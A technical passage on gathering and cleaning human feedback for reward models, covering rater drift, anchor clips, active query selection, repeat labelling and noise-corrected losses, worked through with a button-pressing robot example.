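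When the correct answers are known, a project can measure raters' accuracy directly. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a collection of people's labels for small photographs of objects such as cats and trucks. They found nine raters who had passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Passing an attention check therefore doesn't guarantee steady work. However, the nine cases are weak evidence of how common such declines are, because some raters would show them by chance. If each half contained 100 photographs, a rater with a constant accuracy of 90% would lose more than 10 points by chance nearly 1% of the time, so a pool of a thousand such raters would include several.

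Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists may have become less able to tell healthy tissue from diseased, which in ratings used to train a reward model would add random error. Or they may have become more cautious, which would be drift in the standard. In that case, they would also have caught more cancers.

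A rater's emotional state could shift judgments as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who judge distressing conversations for long periods may start to prefer replies that offer comfort without conditions. They have no data from raters, so this is a hypothesis, but their calculation shows why such a shift would matter. Suppose that raters make a share f of their judgments under strain, and that strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting reply by δ. The average preference then moves by

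f × δ

With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. Policy training can magnify the effect of this gap. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/β), which is 3.3 for β = 0.1. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not shrink the gap, because f × δ stays the same.

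Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for the shift in records that companies may already keep, such as time stamps, rater identities and the share of distressing prompts each rater has recently seen. They would treat answers that stayed stable over time, after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, as evidence against their hypothesis. Their planned pilot can't settle the question because it compares the replies of three versions of a language model and uses no raters' records.

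### Drift among examiners

Examination boards have studied drift for decades, because a pupil's grade should not depend on when somebody marked the paper. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguishes between drift within a scoring session, where a rater gradually departs from the group's shared criteria, and instability between sessions, where raters apply the criteria differently. A robot project that spreads its queries over several days can have both problems.

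Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that it drifted towards the mean. Some of that drift might not be real, since raters who look unusually harsh in one period often do so partly by chance. During this time, the leaders of the marking groups received reports on the drift and explained them to the raters. The planned comparison with a control group failed, so the study can't show whether the feedback helped.

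*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English writing examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed so much that they were difficult to predict from one examination to the next. A project that brings back last year's rater should therefore measure both again for that rater.

Yet the effect on final scores can be tiny. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that raters grew slightly more severe on some parts of the test and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company sells test scoring and has an interest in this result, but it is plausible because drifts in opposite directions partly cancel when a score combines many answers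 and traits. In a project with one rater and one rating per clip, there are no other ratings of the same clip to offset the drift.

Language-model projects can watch for drift by comparing their raters' judgements with the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues did this throughout their summarisation project, and also gave raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback on their performance. They report that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, but a single figure can't show whether the raters' standard changed over time. Even if the agreement rate had stayed steady, raters and researchers could have drifted together.

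### What a one-point drift does

Suppose the rater's standard rises steadily by one point over 200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The last clip gets a rating one point lower than it would have at the start. The damage from this drift depends almost entirely on the order of the clips.

If the order is random, drift lowers each clip's rating by an amount between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with its quality. The standard deviation of these amounts is 1/√12, or about 0.29 points. With the random error of 1.3 points estimated from the button-pressing study, the total is

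√(1.3² + 0.29²) = 1.33

The variance grows by about 5%, so the 200 ratings are worth about 191 without drift. Few projects would notice.

The same drift becomes bias if better behaviour comes later in the session. Suppose the policy improves, and the true value of its clips rises from 4 to 8 during the session. The ratings rise only from 4 to 7, so the reward model underestimates the improvement by a quarter. If the policy had improved by only one point, the ratings would show no improvement.

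Yes-or-no answers are just as vulnerable to shifting standards. Suppose the clips' true values are spread evenly over a six-point range around the threshold for "good". If the rater's threshold rises by one point, about one clip in six changes from "good" to "bad". Comparisons are less affected because the rater judges both clips by the same standard, so a general increase in strictness cancels out. They don't protect against a change in what the rater cares about. A rater who favours fast presses at first and gentle ones later will rank the same pair differently.

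Drift also approximately cancels when ratings given close together are compared. Within a window of ten ratings, the one-point drift accounts for a difference of at most about 0.05 points, which is negligible next to an error of 1.3 points.

### When a new rater joins

Hiring another reviewer partway through a project can shift the standard by more than any gradual drift. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, describes a case in which this hid an improvement in an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, checking for problems such as long pauses and frozen video. Reviewer A worked on every batch, while Reviewer B joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

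Since both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could compare them without confusing their severity with changes in the agent. Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. By 10 August, this reviewer was scoring 43% of a batch, which lowered the batch average by

0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations

From early May to that date, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which looks like no progress. The adjusted scores rose by 0.102 a month, and reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124. In a reward-model project, the same change of rater would train the reward model to score the policy's later behaviour too low.

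A single correction for severity would not have been enough. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than reviewer A on delays but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures. The gap between them also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. If both reviewers had become stricter together, comparing their overlapping scores could not have detected the change; someone would have had to score recordings from March again in August.

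People who teach robots differ in similar ways. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played a card game in which it had to find three matching cards. Nearly everyone gave successes top marks. When the robot failed, some people scored it by how many of the right cards it had picked, others by how well its cards satisfied the rules, and most by both. A second rater should therefore judge some of the first rater's failed and mediocre clips, where raters are most likely to differ.

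If two raters of the button-pressing robot both score the same 20 clips, with an error of 1.3 points per score, the project can estimate their difference in severity with a standard error of about 0.4 points. This overlap uses 20 of the 200 judgments. It is too small to estimate the difference separately for several criteria, so a small project should keep the same rater throughout if it can.

### Shuffling, anchors, breaks and a time term

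Shuffling the clips is the easiest remedy if they already exist. It turns drift into a little extra random error and makes the drift easier to measure. Even with no repeated clips, fitting a straight line to the 200 shuffled ratings would estimate the drift over the session with a standard error of about 0.5 points, if the clips' true values are spread evenly over six points.

But a project can't shuffle clips that its policy hasn't produced yet, and asking every query at the start risks the kind of failure Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong. A compromise is to collect, say, four batches of 50, shuffle each one and include some clips from earlier batches. The rater then sees old and new behaviour together, and drift within a batch stays small. Differences between batches remain, and the project can measure them with the anchor items.

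Anchor items are clips that the rater judges again at intervals. Because the clips stay the same, any systematic change in their ratings must come from the rater. Examiners use a similar method. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a state-wide assessment in which raters scored the first year's tests again so that the researchers could put the second year's results on the same scale.

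With few anchors, the estimate is rough. Here are two ways of using 15 repeat ratings, again assuming an error of 1.3 points:

| Design | Standard error of the drift over the session |
|---|---|
| 5 anchors, once in each of four batches | 0.78 points |
| 15 anchors, once at the start and once at the end | 0.47 points |

The second design is better for measuring a steady drift, while the first can also show when the standard changed. Subtracting the estimated drift from the late ratings reduces error on average only if the true drift is larger than the standard error of the estimate. With five anchors, correcting a drift of half a point would add more error than it removes.

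The anchors, which are clips repeated during a session to check for drift, should range from poor to excellent. A rater whose expectations rise may mark down mediocre clips but still give perfect ones 10 out of 10, so perfect anchors alone would not reveal the drift. The anchors should also look ordinary, because a rater who recognises a striking clip may simply repeat the earlier rating, which would hide the drift.

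Breaks cost little money, but two five-minute breaks would lengthen a half-hour session by a third. They are meant to reduce fatigue, but the rater may come back with a slightly different standard. Showing the rater a few anchors after each break makes it possible to check for this.

A project can also estimate the drift while it trains the reward model, by adding a time term:

rating = reward model's score + b × position in the session + error

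This works well for shuffled clips. If clip quality rises with position, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a better policy from that of a more generous rater. When quality and position have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of b is 2.3 times as large as with shuffled clips, even if the reward model can represent quality perfectly. Anchors help because their quality does not change with position.

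Mignemi and colleagues use a more flexible model, with a smooth curve for changes in how sharply a rater judges and a separate coefficient for each rater's response to the previous subject, so it can distinguish contrast from gradual change. In one of their applications, five raters judged 30 people on many items each. But with one rating per clip from one rater, a straight line is about as much as the data can support, and the rest of the budget is better spent on new clips.

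### Comparing only nearby ratings

Since drift nearly cancels within a short window, a project can turn ratings into comparisons and discard the long-range differences. Ji and Chen do this in Pref-GUIDE, which learns from people who score an agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1 while it acts. The method has two parts. The first trains a separate reward model for each person:

1. The software takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and assumes that the person's standard stays fixed for that long.
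2. It forms all 45 possible pairs of the ten clips and labels the one with the higher rating as better.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale's range, it labels the pair as a tie.
4. The window moves on by one rating and the process repeats.
5. A reward model learns from all the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The second part combines the 50 people's reward models. Each model scores both clips in every pair, and the clip with the higher score gets one vote. If the two scores are nearly equal, each clip gets half a vote. If 35 models score clip A higher, 10 score clip B higher and 5 score them nearly equal, A's share is (35 + 2.5)/50, or 0.75. A final reward model then learns from these shares, so it also learns how strongly the group agreed.

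Ji and Chen tested both parts on a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. After the people left, the reward models guided training for another 15 or 50 minutes. The baseline, GUIDE, trains its reward model to predict the ratings directly. For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, individual Pref-GUIDE models led to better policies than GUIDE in all three games. For all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results for both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it also beat a reward that experts designed by hand.

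The direct evidence for drift in these data is visual. Ji and Chen plotted the clips so that similar ones lay close together, coloured each point by its rating, and saw very different colours side by side. They also picked out nearly identical clips from distant moments in one person's sessions that had received very different ratings. Random error would produce both results too. Showing drift would require the ratings of similar clips to move in a consistent direction over time, or at least to differ more as the time between them grows.

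An experiment without the windows provides better evidence. When the software drew pairs from the whole session, the policies got worse. If ratings contained only random error, pairing clips from far apart in the session should have been at least as useful, because clips from different stages of training tend to differ more in quality. Drift would explain the decline, but another possible explanation is that a short window compares clips from the same part of the game, where the better action is easier to learn. Ji and Chen ran this experiment only with the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests.

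The number of pairs also overstates how much information the feedback contains. Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 ratings, from which the moving window produces about 54,000 training pairs. Only about 11,000 of these are distinct, since two neighbouring ratings share up to nine windows. The distinct pairs are not independent either, because if a person accidentally rates a clip too highly, it looks too good in every pair that uses that rating. If the rating errors are independent and have equal variance, the errors of two pairs that share one rating have a correlation of 0.5.

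The button-pressing project could use the same windows on its 200 ratings. This would protect against drift but add no information about the robot, because the 1,755 resulting pairs would contain at most 199 independent differences. The 5% band would have little effect, since only equal ratings would count as ties on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. Shuffled clips would suit the method better than Pref-GUIDE's own material, because ten clips in a row would show ten different movements instead of five seconds of the same one. The voting stage cannot be used with one rater, and 50 raters at 10 minutes each would take more than eight hours in total.

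## Choosing which queries to ask and when to ask again

A project that collects answers in batches can use the early answers to decide what to ask next. This approach, called active querying, aims to choose the pairs from which the reward model can learn the most. But people often find those pairs hard to judge, so their labels are noisier.

### Asking where reward models disagree

The usual method trains several reward models on the same answers, each from a different random starting point. Each model then predicts, for a large set of candidate pairs of clips, how likely the rater is to prefer clip A. The rater sees the pair whose predictions have the largest standard deviation. If three models predict 90%, 92% and 95%, the answer will probably change them little. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the standard deviation is 33 percentage points, and at least one model will have to change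 considerably whichever clip the rater picks.

In theory, this rule avoids pairs of equally good clips, because all the models would predict about 50% for them. But *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* found that, with human raters, the selected pairs often looked identical. Two clips might differ only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints, for example. This is probably because a few dozen answers contain no evidence about most small differences, so each model scores them more or less arbitrarily. One model may predict 10% and another 90% for two clips that look the same.

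If the rater guesses on such a pair, the query is wasted, and training on the guess will strongly shift the predictions of any model that had confidently predicted the other clip.

This problem doesn't appear with programmed raters, because they add up the true rewards and can always tell two clips apart. Even with such raters, disagreement sampling helped a robot learn to open a drawer in the paper's tests but made no difference on some other tasks. The paper also cites earlier findings that active methods were not much more efficient than random selection.

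Two methods from 2026 select pairs that people may find harder to judge. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, select pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, since a policy most needs accurate scores for the behaviour it is likely to adopt. But two good clips are often harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, and the experiments used simulated labels, so they don't test how well people would judge such pairs. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, first use a model that needs little compute to label each pair by comparing the images with a description of the task. They keep the label if the reward model's prediction agrees with it and reverse it if the two conflict strongly. Only the uncertain pairs in between go to a person or a model that needs more compute.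 They report needing 50–80% fewer labels from this second source. A human rater's effort would probably fall by less than that, because the method removes the easy pairs.

### Skipping and ties

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* let raters skip pairs, selected more pairs at random, and trained the policy for longer between feedback sessions. It made all three changes together, so the results don't show how much skipping helped by itself. Raters also seemed to find it easier to tell clips apart when the reward model had already learned from other tasks, because the robot then handled objects more.

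A skip still takes the rater's time, and it tells the reward model nothing about the two clips. An "about equal" answer is more useful because it suggests that the gap in reward is small. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, add such ties to the Bradley-Terry model through δ, the smallest difference that a rater can perceive:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

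P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, raters call two equally good clips "about equal" 46% of the time. This falls to 22% for a gap of 2 and 4% for a gap of 4. Simulated users who had this option gave fewer wrong answers. An interface should therefore offer an "about equal" button for clips that the rater can judge and finds equally good, and a "skip" button for clips that the rater can't judge, and it should explain the difference.

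### Questions that are informative and easy to answer

Bıyık and colleagues select queries by expected information gain, which takes the rater's uncertainty into account as well as the model's:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a 50–50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The first term is high when the model can't predict the answer. The second term, an average over all the reward functions that are still plausible, is high when raters would hesitate even if they knew exactly what they wanted.

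Suppose the button-pressing project doesn't yet know whether its rater cares more about speed or about gentleness, and considers both equally likely. It has two candidate pairs:

| Pair | Chance of preferring A if speed matters | Chance of preferring A if gentleness matters | Model's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical presses | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
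| A fast, rough press (A) and a slow, gentle one (B) | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The model's predictions are equally uncertain for both answers, but only the second answer would reveal much. If random slips also flipped 14% of the answers, both gains would fall by about half, but the second pair would still be far better. An easy question can also reveal little. If A were a successful press and B a complete miss, the rater would choose A whatever they cared about, so the gain would be close to zero.

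Volume removal, an older rule for choosing queries, does not account for the rater's uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the best possible query under this rule compares two identical clips, which is useless. Comparing two nearly identical options can be almost as useless. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

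In simulations of four robot tasks, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal. Its queries also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, but only slightly fewer than random queries. In tests with people, 15 participants judged two simulated tasks and 12 judged a real robot, each answering 15 queries from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated ones. The conditions were favourable because the reward was a weighted sum of known features, which participants had ranked beforehand to help them answer consistently.

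The study did not compare information gain with ensemble disagreement, which would also choose the second pair in the table. Both methods fail if the models wrongly predict 90% and 10% for clips that look the same, because the estimate of the rater's uncertainty comes from those predictions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human. A project could improve that model by recording which pairs its rater skips and excluding similar pairs.

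They also derive a rule for when to stop asking. Each query's score is its information gain minus a penalty for burdens such as the rater's time, and querying stops once even the best score is negative. The proof assumes that no new kinds of query will become available. But while a policy is still learning, later clips may show new behaviour, so a low gain is then a reason to save the remaining queries until the policy has changed.

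### Asking for the reason

Researchers can also ask more about each pair instead of choosing different pairs. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two simulated drives and then name the feature most responsible for their preference, such as speed or distance from other cars. If a driver prefers a clip that is both slower and farther from other cars, researchers can't tell from the comparison alone which of the two mattered. The driver's answer tells them which weight in the reward function to adjust.

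In a pilot with a few users, comparisons were also more accurate when paired with a feature question. Basu and colleagues measured accuracy with a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. It was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 with a feature question. For a reward gap of 0.5, this would raise the chance of choosing the better drive from 69% to 94%.

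The feature question may not have caused the difference in accuracy. To make that question easy to answer, the algorithm chose drives that differed in only a few features, which also made them easier to compare. Most users believed that the question itself helped, rating this 6.0 on a seven-point scale, but they could hardly separate its effect from that of easier pairs. Asking the feature question about half of an otherwise identical set of pairs would separate the two effects. Basu and colleagues' simulations of imperfect users can't, because they assume the difference in accuracy found in the pilot.

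Users could also answer "I don't know" to the feature question, and the algorithm still learned from the comparison. It predicted this answer for pairs in which all the features contributed about equally to the preference, and gave those pairs lower priority. Raters in the button-pressing project could be asked whether speed, force or the movement of the button mattered most, if the project's reward model uses those measurements. A neural network trained directly on video has no separate weight for each measurement, so there would be no weight for the answer to adjust.

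### Repeating a query or asking a new one

If a rater makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask three times and take the majority answer. At a flip rate of ε, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For a rater who flips 20% of labels, taking the majority of three labels on the same clips halves the error rate to about 10%. However, the majority label retains only 0.63 of a clean label's information, while three labels on new clips retain 0.36 each, or 1.08 together.

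| Flip rate | Error of a majority of three | Information in the majority label | Information in three new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.97 | 2.43 |
| 14% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 22% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

However noisy the rater is, the majority vote of three labels on one clip never contains more than 75% of the information in three labels on new clips. Part of the loss comes from treating a two-to-one vote like a unanimous one. When 20% of labels are flipped, training on the full vote raises the information slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. Even then, each further label on the same clip adds less than the one before. The first adds 0.36, the second 0.17 and the third 0.13.

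*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found diminishing returns from real labels when predicting how a panel of raters would judge emotions in conversations. In three datasets, a second additional label on an item improved the predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over many items did better than concentrating it on a few in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. These labels came from different people, so a second one could also reveal real disagreement between people, which repeats from a single rater would not.

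Relabelling the same clips can still be better than labelling new ones when the learner fits every label closely. Suppose a model copies the label of the most similar training clip, and the project has 150 queries at a flip rate of 20%. With 150 clips labelled once, the most similar clip might deserve a different label 10% of the time, and the model would be wrong 26% of the time. With 50 clips labelled three times, the labels are more accurate, but the most similar clip is more likely to deserve a different label. The model still makes fewer errors if that happens less than about 20% of the time. Most reward models fall between this one, which copies label errors, and one that averages them out.

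The best number of labels per clip also depends on the cost of new clips. At a 20% flip rate, three labels per clip become the better choice once a clip costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label. At the button-pressing rater's flip rate, the threshold is about 2.8. Clips cost almost nothing if the robot records itself anyway, but they could easily pass the threshold if someone has to reset a kitchen for each one.

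*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) concludes that labelling everything several times can bring a considerable advantage whenever preparing new items costs something. It generally favours repeating only a carefully chosen set of items, selected by combining different measures of uncertainty. A simple version would repeat the labels that contradict the reward model. Suppose the flip rate is 14% and a well-calibrated model gives a clip a 90% chance of being "good". If the rater calls it "bad", there is a 59% chance that the label is a flip, compared with 2% if the rater calls it "good". The project would then check only labels that contradict the model, so errors that agree with it would survive. Such repeats also can't replace the random ones in the pilot.

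*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concerns datasets in which each item has just one noisy label. Such a dataset has no repeated answers, so a flip rate can't be calculated directly from it. Even a project that uses nearly all its queries on new clips should therefore repeat a few.

Repeat ratings are also useful for test labels, because a wrong test label counts against a reward model that was right. At 20% flips, even a perfect model would match only 80% of single labels, but about 90% of majority labels from three ratings. However, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about comparisons, a sufficiently large budget can favour labelling more items over repeating labels. A small project has only a rough estimate of its flip rate, so it can't reliably correct for errors in single labels.

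### Dividing money between kinds of judgment

A project may also have to choose between a cheap judgment and an expensive one. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a case where a person can either say which of two AI predictions is closer to the truth, at a cost of 1, or determine the true value, at a higher cost of ρ. They show that the best plan includes some cheap comparisons if

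ρ > information added by a true value / information added by a comparison

If a true value adds four times as much information as a comparison but costs ten times as much, the project should buy comparisons. But it also needs some true values if they contain information that comparisons don't, because the variance of the estimate then grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

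The theory assumes that comparisons contain no errors. A rough correction multiplies their information by the fraction retained, 0.53 for the button-pressing rater, so a true value would have to cost more than 7.6 times as much as a comparison, instead of four times. Dong and colleagues also estimate statistical quantities, such as the link between hedging words and politeness, instead of training a reward model. Their politeness experiment used 1,000 fully labelled requests to work out the best division, five times the whole budget of the button-pressing project. A project that small can apply the principle but has to choose the proportions by judgment.

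### A plan for the 200 queries

One reasonable plan for the button-pressing project, with yes-or-no answers in four batches of 50, is:

| Batch | New training clips | Pilot repeats | Anchors | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 125 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 200 |

The pilot comes first because its result may change the rest of the plan. If 11 or fewer of the 20 repeated answers match, the project should stop and fix the question before asking the other 150 queries. A rater who answered by tossing a coin would score that low 75% of the time, while a rater whose repeated answers generally match 76% of the time would do so only 3% of the time.

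The 15 anchors are pilot clips that the rater rates again in the last batch, so only the second rating is extra. They measure a change in the share of "good" answers with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. This is precise enough to show only a large drift clearly, but that is also the kind that would spoil the training data.

The test uses 20 randomly chosen clips that never enter the training data. Each is judged once in batch 3 and again in batch 4, and the project scores the reward model only on the 15 or so clips whose two answers match. For a model whose true accuracy is 85%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, almost the same as with 40 clips judged once. Judging each clip twice makes the result depend less on the pilot's estimate of the flip rate. If the true rate were 30% instead of 14%, the corrected accuracy would be about 10 points too low with matching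 pairs but 16 points too low with single labels. Leaving out the clips whose answers changed makes the test somewhat easier, because borderline clips change most often.

If the training uses every answer, including the repeats, its data are worth about 71 clean labels, compared with 105 if all 200 queries had gone to new training clips. That is a large loss, but without the queries used for other purposes, the project couldn't tell a working reward model from a broken one.

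The clips in batch 1 should be chosen at random, since selecting by disagreement requires a trained ensemble. For the remaining 95 training clips, the project could choose half at random and half by how much the ensemble disagrees about whether the clip is a success, with a skip button for both. If the rater skips the high-disagreement clips much more often than the random ones, the last batches should go back to random selection.

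## Training a reward model on few and noisy labels

Plain training treats every label as correct. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write out what this means when a label is wrong with probability ε:

expected loss = (1 − ε) × loss on the correct label + ε × loss on the wrong label

Because of the second term, the reward model partly learns to fit labeling mistakes. Several methods try to reduce this, but each relies on an assumption about the errors, for example that they are random flips at a known rate, have high loss, come mostly from certain raters, or contradict the labels of similar items. A project with 20,000 labels can check such an assumption against its data, but a project with 200 mostly has to choose one in advance.

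### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A corrected loss allows for flips with the same formula as the earlier calculation of their cost. If P is the reward model's predicted chance that the recorded label is the rater's settled answer, then

corrected loss = −ln[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)]

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same formula in research on ranking items from crowd comparisons, where each worker has a separate error rate. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is one example of this loss.

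Two other losses use the flip rate differently:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) ln P − ε ln(1 − P)

unbiased loss = [−(1 − ε) ln P + ε ln(1 − P)] / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing adds the loss for the opposite label, with a small weight. The unbiased loss subtracts that weighted term instead and rescales the result, so that its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels.

For example, suppose the reward model scores clip A 4 points above clip B, which means a 98% chance that the rater prefers A. The rater does prefer A but clicks B by accident. With a flip rate of 14%, the losses respond as follows:

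| Loss function | Loss on the accidental B | Effect of the accidental B on the gap | Effect of a correct A on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.02 | narrows it (0.98) | widens it (0.02) |
| Smoothed | 3.46 | narrows it (0.84) | narrows it (0.12) |
| Corrected | 1.88 | narrows it (0.08) | widens it (0.02) |
| Unbiased | 4.80 | narrows it (1.18) | widens it (0.21) |

The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the gradients. The corrected loss has a very small gradient on the accidental label, but the gradient would be just as small if the rater really preferred B and the model were wrong. The model would then learn this about 12 times more slowly than with the plain loss. The difference is small at the start of training, when the gaps are close to zero and the gradients are 0.36 for the corrected loss and 0.50 for the plain loss.

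Smoothing narrows the gap even when the label is correct, because its target is an 86% chance instead of certainty. Flips already make a model underestimate large gaps, and smoothing makes this worse. If the rater's settled answer is always A, plain training on the flipped labels converges to a gap of 1.8, and smoothed training to 1.1. Smoothing can still help a small project by limiting overconfidence, but it doesn't correct for the flips.

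A chance labelling error has a larger effect with the unbiased loss than in plain training, and the correct labels make up for it only on average. If every pair has just one label, a flexible model can also lower this loss without limit by memorising the labels and widening every reward gap. The corrected loss can't fall below −ln(1 − ε), so it is the safer choice when labels are few.

All of this requires an estimate of ε, and a pilot of 20 repeats can't distinguish 3% from 30%. Suppose the true rate is 14% and a pair has a true gap of 2 in favor of A. With unlimited labels, plain training estimates the gap as 1.2, and a correction based on 3% raises that only to 1.3. With a correction based on 30%, training widens the gap without limit, because A gets more votes than it could if 30% were flipped. A project that is unsure of the rate should therefore choose a low value. For comparisons,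 another reason to choose a low value is that a repeat test overstates the rate of slips.

Correcting the loss for label errors gave modest gains in tests with simulated flips. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three language datasets and tried many methods, including a loss corrected with error rates estimated from the data. Models trained with this loss explained 12%, 41% and 67% of the variance in the clean test labels, compared with 9%, 40% and 64% for plain training.

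### Filtering and reversing suspicious labels

A wrong label usually has a high loss once the model has learned the general pattern. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use this to clean comparisons while a robot is learning:

1. Before any feedback arrives, the policy explores without human input and the reward model trains on a substitute reward. This "warm start" gives the reward model a reasonable starting point.
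2. For every labelled pair, the software calculates the KL divergence between the label and the model's prediction. For a definite label, this is simply the usual loss, −ln P.
3. Labels below a lower threshold count as trustworthy. This threshold allows for unstable training and for changes in the policy's behaviour.
4. If the divergence exceeds a higher, preset threshold, the software reverses the label.
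5. The reward model trains on the trusted and reversed labels and leaves out the rest. The software repeats the selection as the predictions change.

The justification in *RIME* is a lower bound on the divergence of a wrong label. For definite labels, the bound is easy to derive. If the model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ, it gives each correct answer a chance of at least exp(−ρ). A wrong label then has a chance of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so

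loss on a wrong label ≥ −ln(1 − exp(−ρ))

For ρ = 0.2, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.2 and wrong labels have a loss of at least 1.7, so any threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly. For ρ = 0.5, the minimum loss for wrong labels falls to 0.9. Once ρ reaches 0.69, the two ranges meet, and a threshold is no longer guaranteed to separate the groups. The argument therefore assumes that the model already predicts every correct label well, which is what the filter is supposed to help achieve.

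Reversing a label is riskier than dropping it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a label is more likely flipped than correct when P, the probability the model gives the recorded label, is below the flip rate ε. At a flip rate of 14%, this means a loss above 2.0. To be 95% sure of a flip, the project would need a loss above 4.8, which corresponds to a P below 1%. A neural network trained on a few dozen labels can easily make predictions this confident, but they are often wrong.

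This makes filtering riskier for small projects, because a rare but correct label looks like a mistake. Suppose the robot arm presses the button with its wrist in 1% of the clips, and the rater correctly labels these "bad" because the wrist could damage the panel. A dataset of 20,000 clips contains 200 such presses, and even if 14% of their labels are flipped, about 172 are still labeled "bad". Random flips would not produce that pattern, so the model can learn the exception, and the loss on these labels falls. A dataset of 200 clips contains only two such presses among many successful ones, so their labels have a high loss and the filter removes them.

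The mistake then reinforces itself. Without the two labels, the model becomes more confident that pressing with the wrist is good, so the loss on them rises further and may pass the threshold for reversal. The policy would then train on a reward model that gives the dangerous press a high reward. Cheng and colleagues recognise that wrong selections accumulate and intend the warm start to counteract this, but a substitute reward contains no information about wrists and panels.

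### Errors tied to the robot's behaviour

People make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips show in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. A programmed rater compared clips of three simulated robots, and the researchers altered 10% to 40% of its answers. They used 1,000 queries for the walker and the cheetah and 4,000 for the quadruped, with five training runs for each condition.

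In "magnitude" noise, the chance of an error depends on how strongly the two robots drive their joints. "Margin" noise flips the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar scores. A hybrid version also takes into account how similar the clips are. The table shows RIME's average final return, where higher is better:

| Robot and error rate | Uniform flips | Magnitude | Margin | Margin and similarity |
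|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 905 | 918 | 762 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 625 | 498 | 369 |
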